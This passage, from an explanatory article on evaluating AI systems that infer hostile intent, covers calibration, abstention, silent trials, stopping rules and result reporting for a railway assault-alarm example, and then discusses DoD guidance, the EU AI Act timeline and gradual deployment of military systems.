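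Each claim needs its own sample. If the railway wants to know the hit rate both at night and by day, it needs about 62 assaults from each. If only ten assaults a year are stabbings, collecting 62 stabbings would take about six years. A sample of all assaults could be mostly drunken shoving, so the railway should not use the result to claim that the system prevents stabbings.

### Step 4: Check the scores and the option to abstain

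Many systems attach a probability to each alarm. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often assaults follow. For example, an assault should follow about 4 percent of the alarms scored at 4 percent. Testers can check this by grouping alarms by score and counting how many in each group were followed by an assault. The table shows an invented example covering 30 days.

| Probability shown to staff | Alarms | Assaults that followed | Actual share |
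|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| 4% | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| 30% | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

The system ranks alarms well but exaggerates its highest scores. A staff member who reads "30 percent" may approach the passenger more warily than one who reads "13 percent", and the passenger may react to that. The railway could correct the displayed number without retraining the model. It could also have staff check the highest-scoring group first, since that group contains over half of the assaults but only a sixth of the alarms.

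Good calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. One that gave every passage a probability of 1 in 200,000, the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify hostile intent. Testers also need to check calibration separately for different stations and groups of passengers, because scores that are too high for one group and too low for another can average out.

Sometimes a system should decline to give a score, for instance when a camera is dirty or a crowd hides people's bodies. Testers have to count these cases. Suppose the system abstains on 5 percent of passages, mostly on packed platforms late at night, and those passages include three of the day's ten assaults. If it catches six of the other seven, the vendor can report a hit rate of 86 percent on the passages the system scored, even though the railway would receive warnings of only 60 percent of all assaults.

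Abstaining is safe only if something else takes over. The guidebook describes a design called runtime assurance, in which a monitor continually checks whether the main model is dependable and, if not, switches to a simpler, more reliable one. Testers have to check that the monitor recognizes unreliable cases, that the switch is quick enough, and that the fallback works. At the railway, the fallback would be a person in the control room. If the system abstained on 5 percent of passages, that person would receive 100,000 a day, far too many to watch, so in practice abstaining would mean not raising an alarm.

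Small changes in the picture can also flip the system's output. The guidebook advises testing worst-case performance separately from average performance, because learned models can fail suddenly on inputs between those a normal test covers. Testers could take footage of an assault that the system caught, darken it slightly or shift the camera angle by a degree, and check whether the system still raises the alarm. Using each result to choose the next change finds weak spots faster than varying the footage at random. Because the testers are searching for failures, the resulting failure count can't be used to estimate the hit rate.

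### Step 5: Run it silently, then on a small scale

In a silent trial, the software runs on live cameras but nobody sees its alarms. Unlike a test on recordings, this shows how well the system works with broken cameras and slow connections, and whether its alarms would have arrived in time. It also leaves people's behavior undisturbed. If staff approached everyone the system flagged, evaluators could not tell a prevented assault from a false alarm.

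After each silent alarm, a reviewer watches the footage of what happened next. Testers can calculate precision from these reviews, but to calculate the hit rate they need assaults they found without the system's help, such as those in police reports. If two assaults a day leave a clear record, collecting 62 takes 31 days.

A silent trial raises a moral problem because, if the system works as hoped, over 31 days it will flag about 250 assaults that nobody tries to stop. The railway can reduce this problem by testing on old recordings first, where the outcome can no longer change, and by keeping the silent trial as short as the sample size allows. Skipping the trial would also risk harm, because staff would approach 200 people a day based on flags that might be no more accurate than chance.

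Next, the railway could try limited use by switching on the alerts on randomly chosen days at stations that account for a fifth of its passengers and assaults. If staff prevent 40 percent of assaults there on days with alerts, there would be about 72 assaults over 60 such days, compared with 120 over 60 days without alerts, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Detecting a 10 percent reduction would take about two years of days with alerts and two years of days without. This comparison measures the number of assaults, which is what passengers care about, and it also reflects mistakes by staff who respond badly to a correct alarm.

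The railway should write its stopping rules before it starts. Here are some it could use at those stations:

- Every five weeks, staff count the assaults that no alarm preceded. With about 70 assaults and a hit rate of 80 percent, they should find about 14. At 24 or more, the alerts go off.
- The alerts go off on any day with more than 60 alarms, since 40 are normal.
- Any injury that results from a staff response triggers a review before the alerts resume.
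- A software update sends the system back to a silent trial.

The first rule works even though staff prevent assaults, because it counts only assaults the system missed. If the hit rate stays at 80 percent, the rule stops the system by mistake in about 1 percent of five-week periods. It detects a fall to 50 percent about 98 percent of the time, but a fall to 70 percent only about 28 percent of the time. A stricter rule would detect smaller declines but would also stop a working system more often.

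The railway also has to decide in advance when it will judge success. If someone checks the results five times as they accumulate and stops as soon as one check shows an effect, the chance of wrongly finding an effect rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

### Step 6: Publish the results

The guidebook recommends "model cards", which describe what a model is for and what its known shortcomings are. The railway's report would need more than that, because outsiders should be able to calculate how the system affects passengers. The figures in the table are invented.

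| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision and the response | An alarm sends one staff member to offer help and never triggers a police call by itself |
| What counts as a hit | An alarm at least 30 seconds before the first blow |
| Where the cases came from | 62 assaults from police and ambulance records, and 31 days of live footage |
| Hit rate, with its range | 50 of 62, or 81%, with a range of about 70% to 90% |
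| False-alarm rate, average and worst station | 1 in 10,400 on average and 1 in 3,000 at the worst station |
| Precision at the real base rate | 4%, or about 24 false alarms for each correct one |
| Differences between groups | False-alarm rates by skin color, sex and age, and results on matched pairs |
| Calibration and abstentions | Actual share of assaults at each score, and how many assaults the system declined to score |
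| Comparisons | What guards alone achieved, and how many assaults happened with the alerts off |
| History | Software versions, failed tests, and every time a stopping rule applied |

The report should include failed tests because a vendor that tries 20 versions and publishes only the best one will usually overstate its performance. The railway could reasonably withhold details that would help someone avoid the cameras, such as which movements raise the score, but the counts in the table would not help anyone do that.

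### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense guidebook covers many of the same steps. It includes checks on whether the data represent the intended use, whether the model's precision and hit rate suit the mission, whether testers have separated average from worst-case behavior, and whether someone will track performance after the system enters service. It also states that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable and their versions change quickly.

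The guidebook's advice on people who work with machines goes further than the railway plan. It assesses such a team by what its members know about the situation, how they hand tasks to each other, and what resources they have, including attention. It recommends measuring people's trust, workload and tendency to follow the machine too readily, but notes that measures for the team as a whole are still developing. It also recommends checking whether the team decided for valid reasons, because a good outcome isn't enough evidence. At the railway, for example, a tester might find that staff stopped the right man because he looked poor and the alarm happened to flag him too.

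The guidebook's section on classifiers has only one example close to hostile intent, a model that always answers that "terrorists are not about to attack" and is 99.99999 percent accurate but useless. The section defines hits and false alarms by whether a label truly applies, but doesn't explain what to do when nobody can find out. A tester who follows it can calculate every score correctly from arrest records and still learn little about intent.

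The manual also leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, until test procedures for them mature. Its procedures would therefore not cover a system that uses a language model to interpret radio messages or video. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act with little or no human involvement, which is a different concern from an alarm that a person checks.

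The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, test on relevant and representative data, state the system's accuracy in its instructions, allow for human oversight, and monitor the system after sale. The Act sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false-alarm rate, and it does not cover systems used only for military purposes. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the rules can reach suppliers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it.

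These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them that year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit to a private railway before December 2, 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale by September 2, 2027.

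The amendment also makes it easier for the railway to compare false-alarm rates between ethnic groups in its test. The comparison requires data on passengers' ethnicity, which European law protects strictly. Providers of high-risk systems may now process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

Whether the railway's system counts as high-risk may depend on what it measures. Annex III includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises care in deciding whether an inferred state is an emotion or an intention. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), in discussing a related category, treat a person's gait as a possible basis for biometric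 sorting but exclude clothes and accessories. Software that judges how a man walks could therefore face stricter rules than software that judges his heavy coat, even though the coat may be a worse guide to what he intends. The Act mentions intentions only to decide which systems its rules cover, and leaves open how a provider should show that an inferred intention was correct.

### When a system cannot be tested before use

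A fair objection to the plan above is that it would keep systems meant to detect rare attacks out of use forever. The railway has ten assaults a day to learn from, but a network that suffers one planned mass attack every five years would need 310 years to collect 62 of them. A navy cannot safely stage a real missile attack on its own ship, and a simulation contains only the attackers that its programmers imagined.

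One way to test an intent-recognition system is to widen its use gradually. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organization, compares this to the training of junior doctors. The military would first use only the system's least risky function, under supervision. Meanwhile, the system would record what it would have done with its riskier functions, and testers would use those records to decide whether to allow the next one. A ship's system might start by labeling tracks for an operator while recording when it would have recommended firing.

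Gradual use would produce plenty of evidence about false alarms, because nearly every track is harmless. It would produce almost none about whether the system detects attacks, since an attack may never come. A hospital soon finds out whether a junior doctor's patients recover, but a ship could patrol for ten years without learning whether its software would recognize an attacker. Gradual use also tests the system against opponents who haven't yet studied it, so Porter and colleagues suggest comparing how fast opponents find new weaknesses with how fast the system's owners can repair them. If role-players beat the ship's system after a week and a repair takes a month, an opponent would have the advantage most of the time.

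Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework for the Department of Defense that builds on explicit claims and continues oversight after a system enters service. The developer states exactly what the system can do and supports each claim with evidence. For the ship, recorded traffic could support a claim that the system flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian flights, but a claim that it recognizes 90 percent of attacking aircraft would have no comparable support. Writing the claims down at least lets the commander who has to rely on the system see this difference.

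Porter and colleagues argue that testers cannot wait for perfect methods. Many such systems are already in use and the military has not slowed its buying, so testers who criticize a method should also offer a solution. That is a good reason to develop better tests, but it doesn't make the untested systems safer. A stricter view is that a system should not make or trigger decisions that can kill or imprison someone if nobody can measure its hit rate. The US rules on autonomous weapons fall in between, because they require realistic testing sufficient given the possible consequences of an unintended attack.

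The strict view also has a drawback, because a crew without the software must still judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and the crew of the *Vincennes* got this wrong. Nobody has measured a crew's hit rate against real attacks either. But tests under stress and with realistic equipment can measure how often crews and software each mistake harmless aircraft for attackers. If the software makes this mistake less often, that is a reason to let it challenge a crew that is about to fire. A warning that the aircraft is climbing could prevent a disaster even if the software had never recognized an attacker. Whether to let it recommend firing would depend on its hit rate, which nobody knows.
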